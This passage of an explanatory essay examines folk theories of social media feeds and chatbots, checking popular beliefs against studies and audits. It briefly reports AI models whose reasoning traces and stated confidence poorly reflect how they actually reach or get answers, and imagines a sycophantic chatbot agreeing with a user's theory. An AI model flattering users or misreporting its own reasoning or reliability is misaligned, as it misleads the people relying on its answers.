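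A theory that predicts rankings only because of a correlation can still fail when someone acts on it. If a feed ranks by likes, and posts with more likes also get more replies, a creator who thinks it ranks by replies may predict every result correctly. But if she asks her friends to reply to her next post, their replies won't raise it unless they also like the post. Popowski and colleagues didn't test this, and they suggest that future studies ask people to change a post so that it ranks higher. That would test something closer to what creators need to know, and would expose some of the wrong theories that a prediction task misses.

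### From the experiment to a real feed

Popowski and colleagues expect people to predict most real feeds poorly. In their account, people already have the idea of engagement but don't know what a particular platform counts as engagement or how much weight it gives each part. The researchers used few algorithms resembling those in actual use, and they didn't test that expectation.

In the earlier example of a ranking formula, the order of posts A and B depended on the weight of a reply. Someone who knows only that the feed ranks by engagement cannot predict which of the two will rank higher, but would be able to predict that a widely discussed post will outrank an unnoticed one. A person might therefore do well on broad contrasts but no better than chance on close calls, and the experiment included only broad contrasts.

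The study's other limits may have made prediction easier in some ways and harder in others. Every post was about politics, so differences in tone or quality were probably easier to notice than they would be in a feed that also contained recipes and football. Popowski and colleagues think a more varied feed would add noise without closing the gap between the two groups of algorithms. The task took about 20 minutes, whereas real users can watch a feed for months and compare notes with friends. But the algorithm stayed fixed throughout, and real ones change while people are still working them out.

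Participants also saw the low-ranked posts, which real users don't see. PsyPost's *personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence study finds* describes an experiment in which people learned about categories of items from a sample chosen by an algorithm. When they were later shown items from categories the algorithm had hidden, they applied what little they knew and felt sure of their answers. They assumed the sample was representative. The task was artificial, but feed users have a similar problem if they try to infer a ranking rule from only the posts they are shown.

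Personalization is the most important omission, and it could make prediction easier or harder. The idea "It picks what I like" comes to mind easily and can be held as a single thought. If a feed matched a person's tastes well, that person might predict it well without knowing anything about weights. If it often matched them poorly, or if the formula rewarded replies to posts the person disliked, the feed would not meet the third condition.

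The experiment more strongly supports the claim that people can predict feeds that do one recognizable thing. For example, people should be able to predict a feed that puts posts about food at the top, even if a large language model decides which posts are about food. Popowski and colleagues mention ranking by pro-democratic content as a more serious use. For existing feeds, they suggest showing users a score or explaining more precisely how the different reactions count, but say platforms may resist because the same information helps people game the ranking.

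### How sure people are

Many participants in the experiment knew they were struggling. Those with wrong theories often wrote that they weren't sure or suggested more than one possible rule, and 85 people offered no theory. But the participants had just answered ten practice questions with immediate feedback, while someone using a real feed can go for years without being told they are wrong.

People generally overestimate their understanding of how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they taught participants to use a seven-point scale and had them rate their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read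 an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may be confusing knowledge of what a thing does with knowledge of how it works. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Those who saw pictures of whole devices gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7, while those who saw the same devices with their parts exposed gave 4.22. Because the exposed parts might have lowered ratings by being unfamiliar, a second experiment with 381 students used no pictures. Answering true-or-false questions about the mechanisms of unrelated things still lowered the average rating, but only from 5.11 to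 4.84. These questions were harder than the ones about what things are for, so they may have lowered people's confidence in general.

A feed has no visible parts, and someone who uses one skilfully every day could easily mistake that skill for knowledge of the ranking. Zemla and Corral also cite an experiment on political policies, in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after explaining how a policy would work, but not after listing reasons for it. If the same holds for feeds, users who explain that the company wants money will stay confident. They are more likely to notice a gap in their understanding when they try to explain how a like on Monday changes what appears on Tuesday.

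Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared people's confidence in predicting an AI system with their accuracy. They showed 200 participants 20 sentences from invented restaurant reviews, each labelled positive or negative by a program, and then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. The program added up scores for individual words and handled negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Some participants saw a version with random noise added to the word scores. The noise made their predictions markedly less accurate, but they rated the system as no less predictable. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between how predictable people found the system and how accurately they predicted its labels was 0.05, which is close to zero.

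However, when Schuff and colleagues used a model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for other factors, people who found the system more predictable were moderately more accurate. In a separate study, 200 people judged an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, and their ratings did reflect how predictable it was. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the reviews misled people because everyone has an opinion about whether a sentence sounds positive, and can mistake that opinion for knowledge of the program. People have no such opinion about which class a coloured shape belongs in. If they are right, people's sense of how predictable a feed is should be especially misleading, since they have strong opinions about which posts deserve to be at the top.

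Explanations can increase confidence without improving predictions. In the review study, people who saw the important words highlighted in a heatmap felt better able to predict the program than people who saw the same information in a bar chart, but their predictions were no better. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites similar concerns that explanations of single decisions can lead users to overestimate how well they understand the whole system. The notes that Instagram and LinkedIn attach to recommended posts explain single decisions in this way.

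Studies that record only people's ratings of their own understanding are harder to interpret. Before receiving any explanation, only four of the 24 participants in *Information That Matters* (2024) said they didn't understand an algorithmic decision system well. After the explanations, only one said so, and that person had come to this view by talking about the system. The ratings alone can't show whether the others were overconfident.

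In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) ran five experiments with 2,699 participants and found that people overrate their understanding of how human doctors reach decisions. As a result, people think they understand doctors' decisions better than those of medical algorithms, which they regard as a black box. Feed users may make the same comparison when they call for human editors to replace an algorithm. An editor's choices would probably feel easier to understand, but testing whether people could predict them would require showing people pairs of posts, asking which one the editor chose, and counting the correct answers.

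## Popular theories checked against evidence

Popowski and colleagues could judge whether users' theories were right because they had written the algorithms. For commercial systems, researchers must rely on app traffic, fake accounts, view counts and whatever code or documents become public. Such evidence is available on four widely held theories, about phones that listen, secret suppression, the "not interested" button, and the treatment of links and favoured accounts.

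### "My phone listens to me to choose adverts"

Two-thirds of British adults told YouGov in June 2021 that they had seen an advert for something soon after talking about it, VideoWeek reports, and 34% of those people, or a little under a quarter of all adults, thought their device had been listening unprompted. In the United States, 43% of smartphone owners believed in 2019 that their phone recorded conversations without permission, according to Consumer Reports' *Is your smartphone secretly listening to you*. Generation Z was the most likely to hold this belief in the British survey, so it isn't confined to people who know little about technology. Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, surveyed 886 people in the US, the Netherlands and Poland about it, partly because people who think their devices are listening may speak less freely around them.

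The theory that phones listen to conversations to target ads is technically possible. Phones have microphones, many apps have permission to use them, and voice assistants have to listen for their wake word. The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads Triggered* reports that Google recently agreed to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that its assistant eavesdropped on users and shared their conversations with advertisers.

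In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) examined the code of 17,260 Android apps and found that 43.8% requested permission to record audio. They then ran 9,100 apps that could leak media, using a program to tap through them, and searched the outgoing traffic for images, video and sound. None of the apps appeared to send out audio, but the researchers found 21 cases of other media being sent and classed 12 as leaks. For example, a delivery app called GoPuff sent video of the user's screen to an analytics company without telling the user.

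The test could have missed secret listening. Pan and colleagues did not examine what apps do in the background, which is when a secretly listening app would do most of its listening. An app could also convert speech to text on the phone and send only the text, as two voice assistants in the study did openly. The researchers inspected unusually large transmissions by hand and found no further recordings, but a list of keywords would be too small to stand out. The results are also eight years old and cover only Android.

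In 2024 a pitch deck surfaced in which Cox Media Group, a US media and marketing company, offered advertisers "active listening". In the deck, quoted by Willison (2026), the company claimed that smart devices capture "real-time intent data by listening to our conversations". Many people took this as confirmation that their devices were listening to them. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the service had used no voice data, and that Cox and two smaller firms had been reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the orders became final in August, as MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026) reports. The case removes the best-known evidence for the theory that devices listen to conversations to target ads, but it covers only one product.

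Advertisers have other ways to guess what people want. Data brokers sell profiles that combine location, purchases and interests, and HeySoCal's *Is your phone actually listening to you?* notes that one of them, Experian, uses data about hundreds of millions of people. A person who talks to a friend about sneakers may have visited a sports shop that morning, or the friend may have searched for a pair. The visit or search would then have led to both the conversation and the advert.

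Coincidence can explain the remaining matches between adverts and recent conversations. Scientific American's *No, Your Phone Is Not Eavesdropping on You* cites an industry estimate of 5,000 adverts a day, which seems high, but chance matches would be common even with far fewer. Suppose that someone sees 100 adverts a day and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of matching something they recently talked about. Over a week, or 700 adverts, the probability of at least one match is 1 − (499/500)⁷⁰⁰, or about 75%. They will remember the match and forget the other adverts. To find out whether matches are more common than expected by chance, people would have to discuss randomly chosen products and count adverts for those products and for others they had not mentioned.

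### "My account is secretly suppressed"

People whose posts lose most of their viewers often suspect a shadowban, and platforms have given them reason to. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes platforms' growing practice of reducing the visibility of "borderline" posts, which are offensive but break no rule. Platforms typically don't tell the author or the viewers. Twitter used to deny shadowbanning, but in 2024 X began to acknowledge such practices in its terms of service, according to *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024).

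Twitter sometimes attributed restrictions on accounts' visibility to bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested this explanation by crawling more than 2.5 million profiles for signs of limited visibility. If bugs hit accounts at random, the restricted accounts should be scattered across the network. The researchers compared this with a model in which restrictions spread like an infection between accounts that interact. They found that random bugs were a statistically unlikely explanation, and that the pattern of interactions was a good indicator of where groups of restricted users would be.

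This is good evidence against random faults, but not against systematic ones. People who talk to each other tend to have links, slang and posting habits in common, so a badly tuned spam filter could restrict a whole circle of friends by mistake. A filter designed to silence their opinions could produce the same pattern.

Research on visibility filters also gives a reason not to judge the extent of suppression by the number of complaints. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering made offensive content less visible but did not change how users behaved. The paper also describes an earlier study of Facebook comments by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. When Facebook removed a comment and notified the commenter, that person became less likely to post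 similar comments. When Facebook only filtered the comment from view, the researchers detected no effect, and the commenters may not have noticed. If so, a count of complaints misses many people whose posts are restricted, and it includes some whose posts are only getting less attention than usual for a while.

An individual can rarely settle the question alone. The cooking creator in the earlier example could show that her travel videos did worse at any hour, but not whether her audience or the platform was responsible. The file X has offered users since August 2026 may help if it lists every restriction.

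Claims about motive need still more evidence. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, has said the company used to penalize conservative views, citing internal documents known as the Twitter Files. Such documents can show that staff had tools for limiting an account's reach, but showing political bias would also require comparing how staff treated users who behaved alike but held different political views.

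### "Pressing 'not interested' trains my feed"

The button's label suggests that it teaches the feed what to avoid, and many people use it that way. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 Chinese social media users for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, and 21 had pressed it. But some people have concluded that the button does nothing. The two best-known tests of whether it works, both on YouTube, seem to support opposite conclusions.

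Ricks and McCrosky (2022) ran the first test, *Does This Button Work?*, for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "dislike" signal, removed the video from the watch history, or, as a placebo, did nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, the pair counted as a bad recommendation.

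The second test used automated accounts instead of real users. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick created 140 accounts in August 2022, and 139 ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then repeated a single strategy 40 times to get rid of the topic. Accounts using the "not interested" button reloaded the homepage and pressed it on the first video they found from a list of channels on the topic. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

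| Action | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which video the account disliked |

YouTube is unlikely to have changed much between the tests, because Ricks and McCrosky published their report in September 2022. The tests' designs differ in several ways that could explain the gap in results.

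The automated accounts were more persistent than the volunteers. They did nothing but reject one topic, while the volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so they may have gone on watching similar videos. The gap was especially large for watch history, since forty deletions erased everything an automated account had watched, while a volunteer's click removed one video from a history that might go back years. The placebo group could also still use YouTube's own buttons, which would make the tested buttons look weaker.

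The tests also covered different parts of the site. Liu and colleagues got their 88% on the homepage and found no significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* combines both places in its main result, but it also reports that the buttons worked better on the homepage. A user who clears a topic from the homepage may therefore see it again as soon as they watch a video.

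The two tests disagree about the best button partly because they measured success differently. Blocking the channel did well in Mozilla's test because a video that closely resembles a rejected one often comes from the same channel. The automated accounts in the other test were trying to escape whole topics. After they blocked channels, almost everything that remained on the topic came from channels they hadn't blocked.

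The starting points were also far apart. Before pressing "not interested", the automated accounts had homepages on which 18% to 42% of the videos were about the unwanted topic. In Mozilla's placebo group, only about 2.3% of later recommendations resembled a given rejected video, or roughly one in 43. An 11% reduction would make it one in 49, and hardly anyone would notice. (This is only an illustration, because the 11% comes from pairs that Mozilla had selected as likely to be similar.)

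Neither test gives a figure for the average user. YouTube responded to the automated accounts, which pressed the button single-mindedly, but each combination of strategy and topic involved only five accounts and 50 homepage recommendations. Ordinary use by the volunteers had much less effect. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* says that users who felt the controls changed nothing were right, but every button had some effect in its own experiment.

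In a survey that accompanied the automated test, 44% of US adults who use YouTube did not know that the "not interested" button existed. People who had used it against unwanted videos rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5, and they rated "don't recommend channel" 4.10. Their ranking of the two matches the result from real users more closely than the result from automated accounts.

The best evidence on TikTok comes from *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026). They found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, which let them treat accounts with the same history differently. In a first experiment, all of the accounts had been watching cooking videos. Cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching these videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "not interested".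 Marking videos "not interested" thus reduced the share of cooking by 84% and left the feed statistically indistinguishable from an unpersonalized one. Each of those accounts saw only nine or ten cooking videos among 200, so about ten presses of "not interested" were enough to have this effect.

The researchers then ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The "not interested" button worked better than skipping in ten, and they found no significant difference in the other five. This may help explain why the TikTok users in the earlier interviews were so frustrated. Most of them relied on swiping, and Vera and Ghosh counted only two who had used the button, which TikTok hides in the share menu or behind a long press.

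The improvement didn't always last once accounts started watching the topic again. The topic returned in five of 15 trials for accounts that had pressed the button, compared with 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It happened only after an account resumed watching, so the result doesn't show that the button's effect wears off by itself. But a person trying to avoid betting videos might well watch one in a weak moment. Someone who wants no betting videos could also see ten in an evening, down from 60, and reasonably say the button had failed.

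These figures describe TikTok at one point in time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. It also found that nobody had yet audited Instagram in this way, so the theory remains largely untested there.

### "The platform demotes links or boosts favoured accounts"

Writers and news organizations often complain that posts with links do worse. They can see why a platform might want this, because a reader who follows a link leaves the app and its adverts. A related belief, that the platform favours certain accounts, became popular on Twitter after Musk bought the company and his posts seemed to appear constantly.

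Twitter published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, and readers soon found a label that marked posts by Elon Musk. Other labels marked Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and the company deleted them. But people who thought that Twitter favoured certain accounts were right, because the code also boosted paying subscribers. It multiplied their posts' scores by four for people who followed them and by two for people who didn't. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.20 and lost to post B, which scored 0.34. If A's author had been a subscriber whom the user followed, A would have scored 0.80 and ranked above B.

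The evidence on links comes mainly from view counts. *Revealing The Secret Power* analyses more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US presidential election. Tweets with links to outside sites got as little as an eighth of the views, regardless of their political stance or the site's reliability. Visibility also varied between accounts in ways their posts' political slant didn't explain.

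A gap in views doesn't prove that anyone wrote a rule against links. People who leave to read an article often don't come back to like the post or reply. A model trained on their behaviour would predict fewer reactions to the next post with a link and rank it lower, even without such a rule. X has given both explanations. In November 2024 Musk advised users to put links in a reply and said this was to stop "lazy linking". In October 2025 its head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed the in-app browser, which covered the post so that people forgot to like it or reply.

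Published code isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right. Even with the weights X released in August 2026, someone reading the code wouldn't see a bias against links if it were in the neural network's predictions. Outsiders also can't confirm that the servers run the published version. Finding a boost in the code is therefore fairly strong evidence that the boost existed, but not finding a penalty is much weaker evidence that there was none.

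Creators could test whether links reduce views by writing a batch of posts, randomly choosing which ones include a link, and comparing the views. This would rule out the possibility that posts with links are just duller. To distinguish a deliberate penalty from a learned one, researchers would still need access to the model so that they could add a link to a post while holding the predicted reactions constant.

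### How the theories score

In all four cases, what users describe does happen at least some of the time. This is partly because the theories were chosen for their popularity, and a theory becomes popular when many people have an experience that seems to confirm it. The evidence for the mechanisms users propose is more mixed. Companies' motives are the hardest to check, because researchers can't determine them from fake accounts or traffic logs, and what little is known comes from company statements and a government investigation.

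| Theory | Symptom | Mechanism | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| My phone listens to choose adverts | Real, but nobody has shown that matches are more common than chance | Unsupported: tests found no audio leaving the phone, but did not cover background activity | Partly right: firms want to know what people intend to buy, and one pretended to listen |
| My account is secretly suppressed | Plausible, but seldom verifiable for one account | Right in general: platforms do limit reach without notice | Unproven where users allege political bias |
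| "Not interested" trains my feed | Right for persistent users on YouTube's homepage and TikTok, weak in ordinary use | Right in outline: the feed responds, but the topic can return | Untested: the experiments measured recommendations and not intentions |
| The platform demotes links or boosts favoured accounts | Right on X for both | Boost confirmed in the 2023 code; link penalty may be a rule or a learned prediction | Boost was a paid benefit; company statements about links conflict |

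## Folk theories of chatbots

### A machine that talks

People who use a feed have to infer its ranking rule from posts that other people wrote, whereas chatbot users get replies addressed to them, often in the first person, and can ask for the reasons behind any reply. They can therefore draw on what they know about people as well as machines. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, beliefs about these systems form quickly because people already use conversation to communicate with each other.

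People can treat a machine socially while knowing that it is a machine. Psychologists have found since the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers, and *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible example from the chat logs of 36 undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. Students tended to use ChatGPT more in the week after it apologized to them, and apologies predicted this better than any kind of completed task did. The researchers think students found it rewarding to have a mistake acknowledged and repaired. But keen users may also take more trouble to point out mistakes, so the apologies could be a sign of their commitment rather than a cause.

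In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study how lay people explain chatbots. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own chats, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what it is like and what people can expect of it. Like the interviews with feed users, focus groups can't show how common each theory is.

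### Five common theories

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that "folk" describes a kind of explanation, not the person who gives it, so researchers can hold folk theories too. Some folk theories began as narrower arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a critique of large models, their data and their social harms, and became a folk theory when people started using it as a complete account of what chatbots are.

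Lin checks such theories against a short description of how a chatbot works. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The company builds a product around the model, with its own instructions, tools, filters and stored notes. Changing any of these can alter the replies while the model stays the same, so users who complain that "the model got worse" may be noticing a change to the product instead.

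Lin's six misconceptions overlap with five comparisons that users might make.

| Theory | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine: it looks up the answer. | Many chatbots can run a search and add the results to the conversation. | The model still composes the reply, and without a search it relies on its weights. |
| Database: it has stored everything it read and everything I told it. | Models can repeat some passages word for word, and products can save notes about users. | The weights hold a compressed and incomplete version of the training text, and chatting doesn't change them. |
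| Calculator: it applies fixed rules and has no values. | The model is a computation, and some products let it run other programs. | Products often pick tokens partly at random, and training on people's preferences builds in values. |
| Person: it understands me and means what it says. | Models handle meaning well enough to do many demanding tasks. | Fluent first-person text isn't evidence of human beliefs or feelings. |
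| Agent with motives: it wants something from me. | Training can produce behaviour that serves a goal, and some products act on their own output. | The goal needn't resemble a human motive, and nobody may have intended it. |

People who hold the database theory treat three places where information can be stored as one. Suppose that a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she is vegetarian, and on Friday, in a new chat, it suggests a lentil stew. The product probably saved a note outside the model and inserted it into Friday's conversation, though she may conclude that the model learned about her. If there is such a note, deleting it should stop the suggestions. If the chatbot suggests beef later in a very long chat, her remark may have dropped out of the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. Her remark could affect the weights only if the company used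 her chats to train a later model. Someone who believes that chatbots remember nothing could overlook saved notes and tell the chatbot more than they meant to.

The calculator theory leads people to expect the same answer every time, so they may read too much into a single reply. It also encourages the idea that a neutral model lies underneath a removable safety filter. Lin uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to show that this idea is only partly right. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who sees a reply disappear is right that a filter exists, but training also put some of the censorship into the weights, where it remains when the model is run without the app. Independent groups have reduced this remaining censorship by training the model further or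 editing its weights.

People who reject the person theory can go too far the other way. "Just autocomplete" correctly describes how a model produces text, but it is a poor guide to what the whole system can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test when it could query scientific databases, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Lin's claim that current models have no consciousness or unified beliefs is more contentious than the corrections about memory or filters, which engineers can check.

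Whether users see a chatbot as an agent or a machine can depend on their experience. Ammari and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react to nonsensical replies. Novices took these replies as signs that the model was acting on its own, and found them uncanny and frightening. People who had a background in computer science or used chatbots heavily took them as errors and carried on.

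Other theories are more about a chatbot's place in society than about how it works. *Discursively negotiating AI*, a study of online communities, found that users represented a chatbot as both a "creative partner" and a "technology of power". Whether a chatbot gives anyone power depends on who controls it and how people use it, so Lin's description of the mechanism couldn't answer that question.

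### Asking the chatbot why

A user with a theory about a chatbot can ask the chatbot whether it is true. Suppose a user asks whether the company made it more flattering to keep subscribers, and it replies that yes, its training rewarded engagement. The model produced this reply in the same way as any other, by continuing the conversation, so it isn't an insider's confession. The model's only information about the company's decisions is whatever its training text, its instructions or a search happens to contain. The question also included the theory, so a sycophantic model might just agree, and it might also say yes to another user who asked whether the company had made it less flattering.

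A chatbot's explanations of single answers are also doubtful. Many models now write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that these traces are often weakly connected to the process that produces the answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who are used to asking people for their reasons should be cautious about doing the same with language models. People's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong too, but researchers have spent years learning how to detect these errors.

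Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect users. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. The participants were divided into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

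| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for traces, which hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers. Differences of a few points could also be due to chance in groups this small.

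Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote those arguments after the AI had answered. An explanation can therefore satisfy people even when the system that gave the answer did not write it.

A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior can still be useful if it mentions something the user can check. If the chatbot says its replies are brief because of a saved note asking for brevity, the user can look for the note, delete it and ask the same questions several times in new chats. If the replies get longer, that change is evidence that the note was making them brief, whereas the chatbot's explanation only suggested what to test.

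### What one answer says about the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so users generalize from the answers they have seen. This works fairly well with people, since someone who can solve hard physics problems can usually do simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make these inferences about language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Survey respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

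For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the pattern was regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn it from the survey. BERT's predictions suggest people revise their estimates more readily after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

People's inferences often failed. In one case, respondents who saw the model answer an economics problem correctly became more confident that it would get some basic arithmetic right, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another, the model kept track of football players swapping positions but failed on an almost identically worded problem. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

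These failures mean that a more capable model can make more mistakes in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 problems of each of the three kinds. If she gives the first model only the arithmetic, it gets everything right. If she sees the second solve some multivariable calculus and trusts it with all 300 problems, it gets 100 wrong. But it also solves 100 more than the first, so which model is better for her depends on how harmful a mistake is.

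To include that cost, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models with a formula:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the person's estimate that the model will be right, y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if not, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers averaged the scores over pairs of questions and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. A person who follows the formula uses the model when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379).

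The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392. The estimates also came from BERT, which imitated the respondents, rather than directly from people. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The figures imply that people would have given each of the eight models a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so they would have been overconfident in all eight. Newer models fail on far fewer of these questions, so the same generalizations would now mislead people less often. The experiment can't show whether people have become better at spotting the remaining failures.

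### Expecting a chatbot to choose like a person

Many questions people ask chatbots have no correct answer, such as how much of a budget to give to charity. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) studied whether people can predict what a chatbot would choose. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about matters such as gambling, waiting for money and sharing it with a stranger. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choice in those nine decisions and a tenth, all made on behalf of an unnamed user. They earned money for predictions within 10% of the actual average.

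In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. He and colleagues describe the two errors with one formula:

prediction = ρa + (1 − ρ)m + rd

Here a is the person's own choice, m is the average person's choice, and d is how far the chatbot's choice differs from that average. The parameter ρ measures how much people project themselves onto the chatbot, and r measures how much of d they anticipate. Someone with accurate beliefs would have a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. In an invented example, the average person gives a stranger 20 of 100 tokens, the chatbot gives 50, and the person predicting the chatbot's choice would give nothing. With a ρ of 0.5 and an r of 0.2, that person predicts 0 + 10 + 6, or 16 tokens.

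The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of chatbots predicted a chatbot's choices more accurately. In September 2025, they asked a new group of 300 people to predict human choices instead. This group projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but their predictions were much more accurate, so people's own choices are a better guide to what other people will choose than to what a chatbot will.

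GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, and newer models may choose differently. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own choices onto chatbots, because two people with opposite tastes can't both be right about the same reply. The gap between chatbots' choices and the average person's could shrink if developers train models to choose more as people do.

### The confidence gap

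Users also judge whether a particular answer is right, often from its wording alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, the probability it gives to its answer being right. Users don't normally see this number. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

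The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and rating every correct answer above every wrong one would score 1.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were also too confident overall in the answers that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who assumed that a chatbot is usually right would judge its accuracy badly on these questions, but better on everyday ones.

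In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the explanations. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" rather than "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the gaps between users and models narrowed. Users can evidently interpret expressions of doubt when that doubt is a good guide to the model's accuracy.

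More recent work suggests that a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the confidence a model expresses in words is nearly unrelated to an internal signal that tracks how often it answers a question correctly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models overestimated which tasks they could do. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way for users to learn how reliable its answers are.

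### Machine, tool or companion

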